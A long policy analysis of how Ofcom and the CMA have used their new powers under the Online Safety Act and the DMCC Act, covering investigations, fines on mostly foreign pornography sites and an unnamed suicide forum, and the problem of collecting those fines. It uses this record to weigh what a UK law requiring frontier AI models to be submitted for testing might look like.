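# How Ofcom and the CMA have enforced the UK's new digital laws, and what that suggests for frontier AI testing

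## What powers did the two laws create, and why do they matter for AI testing?

The Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA) and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) gave two existing UK regulators new powers over digital businesses. Ofcom, which also regulates broadcasting and telecoms, enforces the OSA, which requires online services to assess and reduce illegal content and harm to children. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which polices mergers, competition and consumer law, enforces the DMCC Act against the largest digital firms and against businesses of any size that break consumer law. Both regulators began using these powers in 2025 and can fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

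No UK law, including these two, requires anyone to submit an AI model for testing. MPs and researchers have asked for a law that would require developers of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to give a public body access to test them. Its drafters would have to decide who enforces it and with what penalties, and the two regulators' record since 2025 is the closest recent British experience to draw on.

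### Ofcom's procedure under the Online Safety Act

The OSA became law in October 2023, but its main duties came into force only in 2025, on 17 March for illegal content and 25 July for child protection. The child-protection duties include "highly effective" age assurance for pornography, which means checks that establish whether a user is an adult. Ofcom spent most of the time in between writing codes of practice and consulting on them. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, by the legal blogger Graham Smith (2026), quotes evidence to a House of Lords committee in which Ofcom attributed its pace to its duties to consult, to base decisions on robust evidence, to respect human rights law and to hear companies out. Smith criticises the Act's whole design, but he agrees with Ofcom that a scheme that needed dozens of statutory documents was always likely to take years.

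Ofcom's basic tool is the information notice, a legally binding demand for documents, data or answers by a deadline. Ofcom can send one before it opens an investigation, either to the service itself or, under its *Online safety enforcement guidance*, to an outsider who appears to hold relevant information. It can also require a service to run a test or demonstration of its systems, including its algorithms, while officials watch remotely. A company that ignores a notice risks a fine on the same scale as one for breaching a safety duty, and Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* has a separate section on criminal liability.

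According to the law firm Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*, when someone alleges a breach, Ofcom makes an initial assessment and opens a formal investigation if the allegation seems to have merit. If Ofcom does not then close the case, it issues a provisional decision, which the statute calls a provisional notice of contravention. The threshold is fairly low. Under section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom needs "reasonable grounds for believing" that the provider has failed, or is failing, in a duty. The provider may reply in writing and may also fix the problem at this point. Under section 132, Ofcom cannot issue its final finding, the confirmation decision, until the deadline for that reply has passed.

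The *Online Safety Act 2023* also limits when Ofcom can serve a company another provisional notice for the same duty. Ofcom can do so only if the company has failed again, the failure has continued past a period set in the earlier notice, or Ofcom has withdrawn the earlier notice.

A confirmation decision can order the company to take particular steps and can carry a fine. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* gives the ceiling as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying worldwide revenue is simply the revenue figure that the Act uses for this sum. Written out, with $R$ for that figure:

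$$\text{maximum fine} = \max(£18\text{ million},\; 0.10 \times R)$$

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million if its qualifying revenue is £180 million or less, so in theory a hobby forum could owe many times what it earns in a year. Above £180 million, the maximum is 10% of qualifying revenue, which would be £5 billion for a company with £50 billion. Ofcom can add a daily penalty while a breach continues, and it can sometimes hold another company in the same group liable. It must allow at least 28 days for payment.

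For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court to order business disruption measures, which make third parties, such as internet or payment providers, restrict or stop serving a site in the UK. These measures have defects, which matter most when the service is based abroad. Ofcom also tries to change many companies' conduct through supervision, which means dealing with them directly without opening an investigation.

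### The CMA's two regimes under the DMCC Act

The DMCC Act contains two enforcement systems with little in common beyond the regulator.

The digital markets regime, in force since January 2025, applies to a company only once the CMA designates it as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity. To designate a firm, the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, and that its group has turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA has nine months to investigate, which it can extend in special circumstances, and a designation lasts five years. So far it has designated Google and Apple. The CMA can write conduct requirements, which are binding rules for one firm, only after designating the firm and consulting on each requirement. A firm that breaks one faces a fine of up to 10% of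 worldwide turnover. The CMA can also use its information powers to make a firm perform a specified demonstration or test, as Ofcom can under the OSA.

The CMA's direct consumer enforcement powers took effect in April 2025 and cover any business that deals with UK consumers, from an airline to a driving school. Before then, the CMA had to go to court to establish that a company had broken consumer law. It can now make that finding itself, according to *Hidden fees, real consequences* by the law firm White & Case. The procedure resembles Ofcom's, with a provisional notice, a chance to reply and a final notice. A legal briefing on Mondaq puts the maximum fine at £300,000 or 10% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA can also order refunds and changes to a website. A company that ignores an information notice risks a penalty of up to 1% of global turnover, plus a daily penalty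 until it responds.

Settlement is the part of the consumer regime that least resembles anything in the OSA procedure described above. A company that admits the breach early and gives up its right to challenge the decision can cut its fine by up to 40%. This gives companies a financial reason not to contest a case, and saves the CMA the work of proving it.

The DMCC Act received royal assent in May 2024. Its digital markets powers became enforceable about seven months later and its consumer powers about eleven months later, compared with nearly seventeen months for the OSA's duties on illegal content. At least for consumer law, the wait was probably shorter partly because the CMA had less to invent. According to Mondaq, the Act left the prohibitions on unfair commercial practices substantially unchanged and mostly altered who could enforce them and how. A testing law would start without an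 established body of rules on what a developer must hand over, so I expect its timetable to be closer to the OSA's than to the CMA's.

### UK law on frontier AI in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, already tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill.

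The Trump administration has already blocked that access once for testing bodies outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute would bind the developer, but it could not lift such an American restriction.

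In a response to a Commons committee, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. But Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) relayed a Politico report that a bill looked very unlikely and that Liz Kendall, then the responsible secretary of state, had all but confirmed this. In February 2026 Narayan said in a written answer to Parliament, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". That puts the burden on the bank or hospital that deploys a model, whereas a testing law would put it on the developer.

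The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a backbench bill against superintelligent AI but had not ruled out narrower national-security measures. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) described one possible measure, a power to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

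Since then, the closest the UK has come to legislating is through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as energy and water. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment's stated purpose was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow.

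People disagree about how far the clause reaches. Elle Smith opposes it in her opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). She reads it as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for refusal. She argues that a developer could be covered as a critical supplier merely because an energy company or data centre uses its model. Jack Miller, writing in *Cyber security* after MPs had debated the bill, thinks it is too weak. He describes a power to gather information after an incident arising from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and adds that when an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

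Miller's narrower account fits the government's stated purpose better, but Smith may still be right about what the wording would permit, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. Neither describes a standing duty to submit every frontier model before release, which a testing regime would need. Lord Tarassenko sought amendments in the Lords to give UK AISI statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

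On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that UK AISI "is not a regulator". The committee argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

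The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or ban deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. However, the committee can only recommend these changes. At the end of November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with evaluation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a Cabinet committee on AI and promises to pass the cyber bill, but contains no commitment to compulsory testing.

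### Why these two regulators are a natural comparison

Both regimes are recent, rely on fines that scale with turnover, and apply to digital firms that are often foreign. Ofcom says that it regulates more than 100,000 companies, many of them based entirely outside the UK. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, and that these firms are beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. By contrast, Ofcom says that anyone who provides online services to people in the UK must obey UK law, wherever they are based. A testing law could apply that principle to models already on sale. It would work less well before release, when a model may have no British users, so Parliament would probably need to rely on some other connection to the UK, such as the developer's existing products here.

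The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect in other ways. Most companies under the OSA are much smaller than a frontier developer. Smith notes in his account of the Act that the government expected it to cover 25,000 UK providers and estimated that 80% of them had fewer than ten staff. In size and number, frontier developers look more like the few firms with strategic market status. Both regulators also mostly act on products that the public can already use, and neither law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it launches a new service.

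A frontier AI testing regime would have to require up to four things of developers. They would have to give notice that a model exists and is nearing release or internal use, since nobody outside the company may otherwise know. They would have to provide access deep enough for real tests, possibly including versions with the safeguards switched off. They would also have to hand over information such as their own test results and incident records. If the law is meant to do more than inform the government, they might also have to delay release until the tests are complete. Existing information notices are a fair precedent for demanding records and a partial one for requiring access, but Ofcom and the CMA have not been using any procedure closely equivalent to compulsory delay.

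## Whom has Ofcom investigated and fined, and why mostly small and foreign services?

Most of the companies that Ofcom has fined under the OSA run pornography sites, and almost all are foreign or do not say where they are based. By October 2025, seven months after the first duties took effect, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to the Society for Computers & Law in *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). On 20 October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that it had opened 41 investigations and closed more than half of them, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* (2026).

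Ofcom also counts the platforms it has investigated, and that number is much larger because one investigation can cover many sites. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* gives a figure of more than 100 in the first 18 months. GRC Report's *UK Watchdog Hits Adult Website Operator With £1 Million Penalty* gives 92 "investigations" by December 2025, but that figure almost certainly counts sites and apps too, since Dawes reported only 41 cases ten months later.

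The fines came more slowly. Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths (2026), told a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October, that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million. The average of nearly three fines per provider seems to reflect mostly how Ofcom counts them, rather than repeat offending. Ofcom usually fines a company once for the safety breach and again for ignoring an information notice, and daily penalties can follow. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance* reports that the pornography company incurred £18,000 in daily penalties over 60 days.

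Ofcom does not appear to have fined anyone else until 30 November, when it fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000. That brought the total to roughly £8 million in fines across 15 providers.

### The fines for missing age checks

The table lists the fines on pornography providers for failing to keep children out. It omits their separate fines for ignoring information notices, as well as other kinds of service that Ofcom has pursued, such as the American message board 4chan and a suicide forum. *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures* (McGrady, 2026), an article in the adult industry's press, reports a small fine that has had little coverage elsewhere.

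| Provider | Service | Fine for the safety breach | Date | What the service did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | One site | £50,000 | Late 2025 | Geoblocked the UK |
| AVS Group | 18 adult sites | £1 million | 4 December 2025 | Ofcom later listed the case under "positive outcomes" |
| Kick Online Entertainment | motherless.com | £800,000 | 12 February 2026 | Added age checks before the fine |
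| 8579 LLC | crazyporn.xxx, hoes.tube, love4porn.com, justpornflix.com | £1.35 million | 23 February 2026 | Still in breach on justpornflix.com when fined |
| Youngtek Solutions | Four adult sites | £500,000 | 27 May 2026 | Added age checks |
| Owner of FTVGirls | FTVGirls | £80,000 | June 2026 | Not known |
| Unnamed operator of Fapello | fapello.com | £600,000 | 9 July 2026 | Added age checks, then geoblocked the UK |
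| Provider of Xgroovy | Xgroovy | £700,000 | 4 September 2026 | Added age checks |
| Web Prime | Adult site or sites | £400,000 | 30 November 2026 | Geoblocked the UK |
| Provider of Porntrex | porntrex.com, porntrex.tv | £250,000 | 30 November 2026 | Geoblocked the UK |
| ZD Media | Adult site or sites | £90,000 | 30 November 2026 | Reports differ |
| Cyberitic | Adult site or sites | £50,000 | 30 November 2026 | Geoblocked the UK |

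These 12 fines total about £5.9 million. Eight came after April 2026, so anyone who judged the regime on its first year would have seen only a third of them.

The entry for ZD Media is uncertain because coverage conflicts on whether it geoblocked the UK. Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports that all the sites in the November group had done so. IT之家's Chinese-language report, *未落实年龄验证且拒绝提供调查信息，英国四家网站被罚 87.5 万英镑*, names only the other three providers.

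Most of the fined providers changed something, and they left the UK at least as often as they added age checks. But Dawes told MPs in October, before the last four fines, that nine of the 11 providers had not paid. Of those nine, two had brought in effective age checks, four had geoblocked the UK, and three were still available and had not dealt with the risks.

Her figure of two is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's announcements that Kick, Youngtek and the provider of Xgroovy had added age checks. Each owed far more than the £135,000 that Ofcom had collected in total, so all three should be among the nine. One of them may have changed course since.

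Some of the variation in the amounts is easy to explain. Inforrm's *Age checks*, by Alexandros Antoniou of the University of Essex, compares the two fines of February 2026. Kick had one main site and brought in adequate checks after Ofcom's provisional decision. 8579 LLC had several sites and was still in breach on one of them at the time of the final decision, which helps explain its larger fine. Ofcom also ordered both companies to list every pornographic site they operate.

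The 8579 LLC case originally covered two more sites, 4kporn.xxx and 429.xxx. Ofcom made no final findings on them because they appeared to have passed to another company, Reply Buzzer, before the provisional decision. Ofcom has since opened an investigation into Reply Buzzer. A change of owner can therefore mean that Ofcom has to restart a case about a site, at least where the evidence and the legal duties attach to the provider.

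### How Ofcom chose its targets

Ofcom used different criteria for different harms when choosing whom to investigate. For pornography, it mostly went by audience size. In January 2025 it began an enforcement programme on age checks, at first for sites that publish their own pornography. On 25 July 2025, when the child-protection duties took effect, it extended the programme to sites where users upload the material. Within days it had opened investigations into the providers of dozens of adult sites, including 8579 LLC, and Ofcom (2026) says it prioritised them by user numbers. Ofcom gave the same reason when it announced the Kick fine.

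Ranking sites by audience led to such obscure companies partly because a site can have a large audience and hardly any business behind it. Between 750,000 and 800,000 people in the UK visited fapello.com in September 2025, yet Ofcom's only contact for it was a Gmail address, and the person who answered claimed to be a lone webmaster. The small size of an organisation like this is a poor guide to how many children could have seen its site.

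The most popular sites had also mostly complied with the age-check rules. Ofcom says all ten of the UK's leading pornography sites now do, so it has to look for offenders among less popular sites.

Cases about missing age checks are also among the easiest to prove. An Ofcom official can visit a site from a UK internet address, browse it and record whether it requires proof of age. Deciding whether a large social network's recommendation algorithm protects children well enough takes far more evidence. Ofcom has mostly approached the biggest platforms through supervision and public demands, such as its March 2026 letters to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

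Some breaches would probably also be easier to prove than others under a frontier AI testing regime, though this is an inference. If a developer had announced a model and then missed the deadline for giving access to it, the regulator could prove the breach about as easily as Ofcom proves that an age check is missing. It would be harder to prove that the access was too limited, or that a developer had an internal model it had never declared.

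#### File-sharing services

Ofcom pursued file-sharing services, including some with very few UK users, because people use some of them to distribute child sexual abuse material. It fined Im.ge £20,000 for ignoring two information notices. Im.ge had an estimated 855 UK users a month, according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*. Several child protection organisations had found abuse material on it. 4chan, with hundreds of thousands of UK users, received the same fixed penalty for ignoring notices.

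Most of the file-sharing cases with a reported outcome ended without a fine. Ofcom had serious concerns about 1Fichier and Gofile, but took no further action after both agreed to install perceptual hash-matching. This technology compares a short digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with those of known abuse images, and can recognise a picture even after small changes. Four other services, Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace, blocked UK users instead. Ofcom dropped those cases too, but said it would watch for sites that encourage UK users to get round a block, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be in another country.

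#### "Small but risky" services

In 2024 Ofcom set up a taskforce for what it calls small but risky services. These are sites that mainly host harmful material, such as graphic violence or content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The taskforce works through supervision, so its results do not appear in the list of fines. Ofcom credits it with persuading two sites dedicated to graphic violence and serious injury to add age checks. Seven more sites blocked UK users, five devoted to violence and two to suicide.

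#### Why the companies are foreign

Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, gives the best figures on where the fined companies are based. Between 1 April 2025 and 30 June 2026, Ofcom fined nine companies that were outside the UK or did not state their jurisdiction. The fines totalled £6.1 million before daily penalties.

In early September, Ofcom said it had fined ten providers. That total matches the nine companies in the freedom-of-information answer plus Fapello in July, so it seems that Ofcom had not yet fined any openly British company.

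Griffiths attributes this to how Ofcom set its priorities. He writes that much of its early enforcement went into smaller services that pose specific risks to UK users, and that the vast majority of those services are based overseas. Ofcom looked for large pornography audiences and for abuse material, and the sites it found were mostly run from abroad, but nothing in its selection criteria suggests that it targeted foreign services.

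British companies probably also comply more often before a case reaches a fine, because a company with a bank account and an office in the UK has more to lose by ignoring a regulator. If so, the list of fines overstates the share of investigated services that are foreign. Ofcom has not published the breakdown of all 41 investigations by country that would show whether it does.

Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator would have much less need to choose among them. What happened after Ofcom picked a target is therefore more relevant to frontier AI than how it ranked its targets, and the Fapello case shows this process in unusual detail.

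### From first email to fine: the Fapello case

According to Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026), officials first wrote to Fapello's published email address on 24 April 2025, three months before the age-check duty took effect. They wrote again in May, August and early November, but nobody replied with any plans for age checks. On 12 and 13 November, officials browsed the site from a UK internet address and found pornography but no age check at any stage, even when they registered to upload and comment.

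Ofcom opened its investigation on 19 November and sent a draft information notice. The operator answered the same day, and two days later it asked which age-check service it could use. It then asked to delay the deadline until the second quarter of 2026. Ofcom replied that it could not endorse a particular supplier and that the deadline had passed in July. Age checks went live on 27 November, eight days after the case opened.

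Four emails over seven months had produced no visible change, but the operator introduced age checks just over a week after a formal investigation began. The quick response shows that the threat of enforcement worked and that the operator could easily have complied earlier.

On 12 December Ofcom demanded the legal name of whoever controlled the site, its qualifying worldwide revenue, a list of any other services, and a copy of its children's access assessment, the written record the Act requires of whether children can access a service. The operator asked for more time to take legal advice and expressed regret about the missing checks. On 13 January 2026 they replaced the age checks with a geoblock. They told Ofcom that no company was behind the site, that its revenue was "incidental", and that it no longer had any links with the UK, but they never supplied their name.

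To fine someone in this position, Ofcom first had to show that the Act applied. It covers a service with links to the UK, which can mean any of three things:

- the service has a significant number of UK users;
- UK users are one of its target markets;
- people in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to think that its user-generated content presents them with a material risk of significant harm.

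Ofcom found no sign that Fapello was aimed at the UK, so it relied on the number of users and the risk to children, either of which would have been enough. It treats the number of users as significant if it is material in the context of the service. Ofcom also found reasonable grounds to believe that the operator had never done the access assessment. When a provider misses that step, the Act treats the service as likely to be accessed by children, so Ofcom did not need evidence that any particular child had visited.

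Ofcom issued its provisional decision on 12 May 2026 and gave the operator until 10 June to respond, but the operator did not reply. On 8 July Ofcom confirmed a fine of £600,000 for the missing age checks and £30,000 for ignoring the notice, plus £200 a day for up to 60 days if the operator still refused to give a name. Ofcom announced the fine the next day.

#### How Ofcom arrives at a sum

The Act contains few rules on the size of a penalty. A penalty must be appropriate and proportionate, and Ofcom must consider the provider's representations, the effects of the failure and any steps the provider has since taken to comply. Otherwise, Ofcom relies on its Penalty Guidelines, which it publishes under the Communications Act 2003. Griffiths told the Lords committee that his team used "a detailed series of metrics", and clarified in his letter that he meant these guidelines.

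Slaughter and May describe deterrence as the central objective of the guidelines. Ofcom has no formula for calculating a fine. It weighs how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, the harm it caused, any financial gain, whether the company took precautions or acted deliberately or recklessly, its past record, its cooperation, and the fines in earlier cases. It also considers size and turnover, but can fine a small service proportionally more if that is needed for deterrence. Ofcom may also set higher penalties where a breach exposes children to harmful content.

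In Fapello's case, several of these factors pointed towards a substantial fine. The breach lasted 125 days, from 25 July to 26 November 2025. The site had a large UK audience and no age checks, and the operator had received repeated warnings. In mitigation, the operator acted fast once the investigation opened, and Ofcom accepted that the later geoblock was an attempt "in apparent good faith" to keep UK users out. Ofcom made no finding about the period after the age checks went live. Since the operator offered no argument about the penalty, Ofcom confirmed the sum it had proposed in May.

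Other cases suggest that the factors only loosely determine the size of a fine. Ofcom fined Youngtek £500,000 for a breach that lasted 60 days across four sites. That is about £8,300 a day, against £4,800 for Fapello, so duration alone does not explain the amounts. Ofcom fined Itai Tech only £50,000 for its safety breach. Slaughter and May attribute this largely to Itai Tech blocking UK users shortly after the investigation opened and providing the information Ofcom wanted, though late. Fapello's operator also acted quickly on age checks but was fined 12 times as much. Its refusal to supply information may have made Ofcom less lenient, although Ofcom fined it separately for that.

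Fapello's fine was about 3% of the £18 million that Ofcom could have imposed whatever the site earned. Even the largest fine in the table, on 8579 LLC, was 7.5% of that figure. The operator therefore could not cap the fine by hiding the site's revenue, but the secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the fine was proportionate. If Fapello earned a few thousand pounds a year from advertising, the £600,000 will never be paid, but if it earned several million, the fine might be an ordinary business cost.

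The case also left unsettled whether geoblocking is enough to comply with the Act. Ofcom described the site as still within the Act's scope despite the block. In Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* (2026), the Age Verification Providers Association reads this as a sign that a block can reduce a penalty without necessarily satisfying the law. The association's members sell age checks and would gain from that reading, but the decision supports it, since Ofcom expressly reserved its position on the site's continuing compliance.

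### What changed beyond the fines

Ofcom prefers to be judged by changes in services rather than by fines, and its strongest evidence comes from the pornography market. At the end of January 2026, six months after the age-check duty took effect, 77 of the 100 leading dedicated pornography services had age checks and another 7 had geoblocked the UK, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026). The remaining 16 had done neither.

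The fines don't explain all of this. By the end of January Ofcom had fined only two of the pornography providers in the table, Itai Tech and AVS. Most of the 77 presumably acted because the law had changed, they feared an investigation, or their rivals were doing the same. The link to Ofcom's action is clearer in individual cases, such as Fapello's. Hqporner.com introduced an age-check method that Ofcom accepts as highly effective, and Ofcom closed that case without a fine on the day it announced the November group. Ofcom also reported that the provider it fined £700,000 in September had put age checks in place.

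Ofcom counts a geoblock as a kind of success, and has openly told providers that they may block UK visitors instead of installing safety measures. Blocking protects children who would otherwise stumble on the site, though anyone with a VPN can still reach it. It also takes a lawful service away from adults in the UK.

Even Pornhub, the market leader, has partly withdrawn from the UK. Greenberg reported for the technology site DIGIT that Pornhub had announced it would no longer admit UK users who had not already registered their age with it. She called this an odd retreat while Ofcom was still fining other services for having no age checks.

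### Did the audience just move to other sites?

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, argues that the law has punished the companies that obey it. It said that traffic to Pornhub had fallen by 77% since the OSA's age checks came in, and that users had gone to sites that do nothing to protect children. According to Biometric Update, which cites the *Financial Times*, Pornhub told Parliament that in June 2026 non-compliant sites held seven of the top ten search results for "free porn". Aylo also points to Ofcom's own data showing that VPN use in the UK has almost doubled. It wants phones and computers, rather than individual sites, to check age, so that the same rule would apply to every site.

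Ofcom replies that the top 10 sites all comply, as do most of the top 100, but admits that "the job is not done".

Both sets of figures could be true, because they measure different things. Ofcom counts popular sites, while Aylo counts its own visitors and the results of one search. A site outside the top 100 can still be the first result of a teenager's two-word search, so Ofcom's figures do not refute the argument about displacement.

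Aylo's figures do not establish it either. A fall of 77% would include adults who stopped visiting rather than show identification, and people who still visit through a VPN and no longer appear to be in the UK. Only some of the rest would have moved to a non-compliant site. Aylo also has a commercial interest in moving the duty from its websites to device makers.

The Fapello decision includes a little independent data on visitor numbers. The site had between 750,000 and 800,000 UK visitors in both September and October 2025, when it had no age checks, and between 800,000 and 850,000 in December, when it had checks all month. There was no collapse like Pornhub's. But these counts may well include people who reached the age check and turned back, and they start after July, so they cannot show whether Fapello gained users when its larger competitors introduced checks.

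The most important measure of the Act's success is whether children see less harmful material. Ofcom published its first statutory report on this on 22 October 2026. The fullest account of the report is *Ofcom finds no significant change for children* (2026) by Rebel News, a partisan outlet hostile to such laws, and it relies partly on a quotation in *Forbes*. According to this account, Ofcom found no significant overall change in the share of children who encountered harmful content in the nine months after the duties took effect, and called the finding "concerning".

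This is a serious result because the regime's own measure of success is outcomes. But it is only an indirect test of age checks on pornography sites, because it covers harmful content generally, much of which children meet on social media. The nine months also ended before Ofcom's pressure on the largest platforms in spring 2026 could have had much effect. Ofcom reported some improvement on YouTube, Pinterest, Facebook, Minecraft and Call of Duty. Still, high compliance among the leading pornography sites had not visibly changed the overall figure.

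### The burden on small, low-risk forums

Another complaint about the OSA is that it burdens small, low-risk forums. A volunteer who runs a hobby forum has to assess the risk of illegal content and keep a written record, and Ofcom recommends a review at least once a year. Most of the UK providers covered by the Act are tiny, so many people are probably in a similar position.

Ofcom's fines offer little support for the complaint. None of the providers in the table runs anything like a hobby forum, and Ofcom's cases against other small services mostly involved abuse material, graphic violence or suicide. However, fines are a poor measure of this burden, because if a volunteer reads about the £18 million maximum and closes the forum, there is no investigation and nothing appears in Ofcom's figures. Ofcom has tried to help with step-by-step toolkits and a revised compliance guide, which it wrote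 with feedback from more than 50 small and medium-sized services. These should make the assessments quicker, but the volunteer still has to do them and remains liable if they are wrong.

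## What happens when a foreign service refuses to pay or blocks UK users?

By October 2026 Ofcom had collected less than 2% of the money it had imposed in fines under the OSA. In his letter of 6 October to the Lords committee, Griffiths wrote that only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them, out of the total of more than £7 million:

$$\frac{£135{,}000}{£7{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

Some of the money may not have been due yet, because the £700,000 fine on the provider of Xgroovy was imposed only in September. Without that fine, the share rises to about 2.1%.

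The two providers that paid owed an average of £67,500 each, while the average across all 11 was over £600,000. Griffiths did not name the two. In June Ofcom had refused a freedom-of-information request for the total it had collected, saying the law forbids it to disclose information about a particular business.

### How Ofcom collects a fine

When a company with assets in the UK refuses to pay a fine, Ofcom asks a UK court to confirm that the company owes the money as a debt. If the company still does not pay, the court can authorise bailiffs to seize and sell those assets. Ofcom calls this relatively straightforward and says the biggest technology companies typically have assets in the UK.

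If a service has no UK assets, recovering the money takes several steps, and any of them can fail. Ofcom has to find out who runs the service and where their money is, often with help from foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists, and serve legal papers on an identifiable person. A court in the other country may then have to recognise the British judgment. Griffiths says some providers have deliberately made themselves hard to pursue, for example by incorporating in places where company registers require little information.

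Ofcom was stopped at the start of this process with Fapello because the site's operator never gave a name. 4chan is a named American company with lawyers, so Ofcom would face difficulty only at the end, in an American court.

Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more often, partly because they are more likely to have UK assets. That is plausible, but the fines up to October are little evidence for it, since Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services based overseas. He says Ofcom has started trying to recover every overdue fine, but he reports no court judgment against any of the companies.

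### The suicide forum

On 9 April 2025, about three weeks after the illegal-content duties took effect, Ofcom opened its first OSA investigation. It concerned an online suicide forum, which Ofcom has never named because of the nature of the service. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025) records that the regulator had already sent the provider an information notice about its risk assessment. The investigation examined the provider's response to that notice, whether the provider had assessed the risks at all, and whether it was protecting users from illegal content, in this case posts that intentionally encourage or assist suicide.

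The provider is based in the United States and, according to Ofcom, repeatedly claimed that UK rules did not apply to it. Nevertheless, on 1 July 2025 it began blocking visitors whose IP addresses appeared to be in the UK. It initially showed those visitors a message promoting ways around the block, but removed the message after Ofcom raised the issue.

In October 2025 Ofcom said that the geoblock had made people in the UK safer, and that it would monitor the block and might reassess the case's priority. On 4 November the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that the forum was still available in the UK. Ofcom confirmed that people with UK IP addresses could reach a mirror site, a copy of the forum under a different domain name, until at least 6 November. It then made the case a priority again.

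In a 6 January 2026 addition to its November update, Ofcom (2025) said it was working towards a provisional decision and was prepared to seek a court order if the provider did not address its concerns. Ofcom issued the provisional decision on 27 February, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

Ofcom issued its confirmation decision on 13 May. It found that the geoblock was inadequate because registered users in the UK could still log in without a VPN. It also found that the provider had failed to carry out a suitable risk assessment, take proportionate measures against illegal posts, or run an adequate complaints system. Ofcom fined the provider £950,000, payable by 12 June, and gave it until 28 May to comply. It said it was preparing to apply to the court for business disruption measures in case the provider did not comply.

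The provider closed the login route but did not pay. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) announced that "all possible legal routes under the Act have now been exhausted". Most people in the UK could no longer reach the forum without a VPN. A very small number of existing members still could, for technical reasons that Ofcom did not attribute to how the provider had set up the geoblock. Ofcom could not find any further change that would block materially more UK users without also affecting users in other countries, and the Act does not allow it to regulate a service's worldwide use. Ofcom also concluded that it could not bring criminal proceedings.

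Ofcom puts the number of UK deaths linked to the forum at "over 130", citing the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns for safer online environments to prevent suicide. An MP's question in April referred to more than 135, and in May the foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors* gave "at least 164". Ofcom may have used an older count by the same charity. All of these figures are for deaths "linked" to the forum, which does not establish that the forum caused each one, though several coroners have cited it in their reports.

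#### The families' objection

LBC's *Ofcom will take no further legal action against suicide forum* reported reactions to the July announcement. Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, said Ofcom had taken 468 days to decide not to seek a block, and bereaved families had needed to push it at every step to keep investigating. The foundation expected more vulnerable people to be groomed on the site and die. David Parfett, of Families and Survivors to Prevent Online Suicide Harms, said the Act was "not working" in Ofcom's hands. Samaritans called the decision a missed opportunity and questioned whether the Act was fit for purpose.

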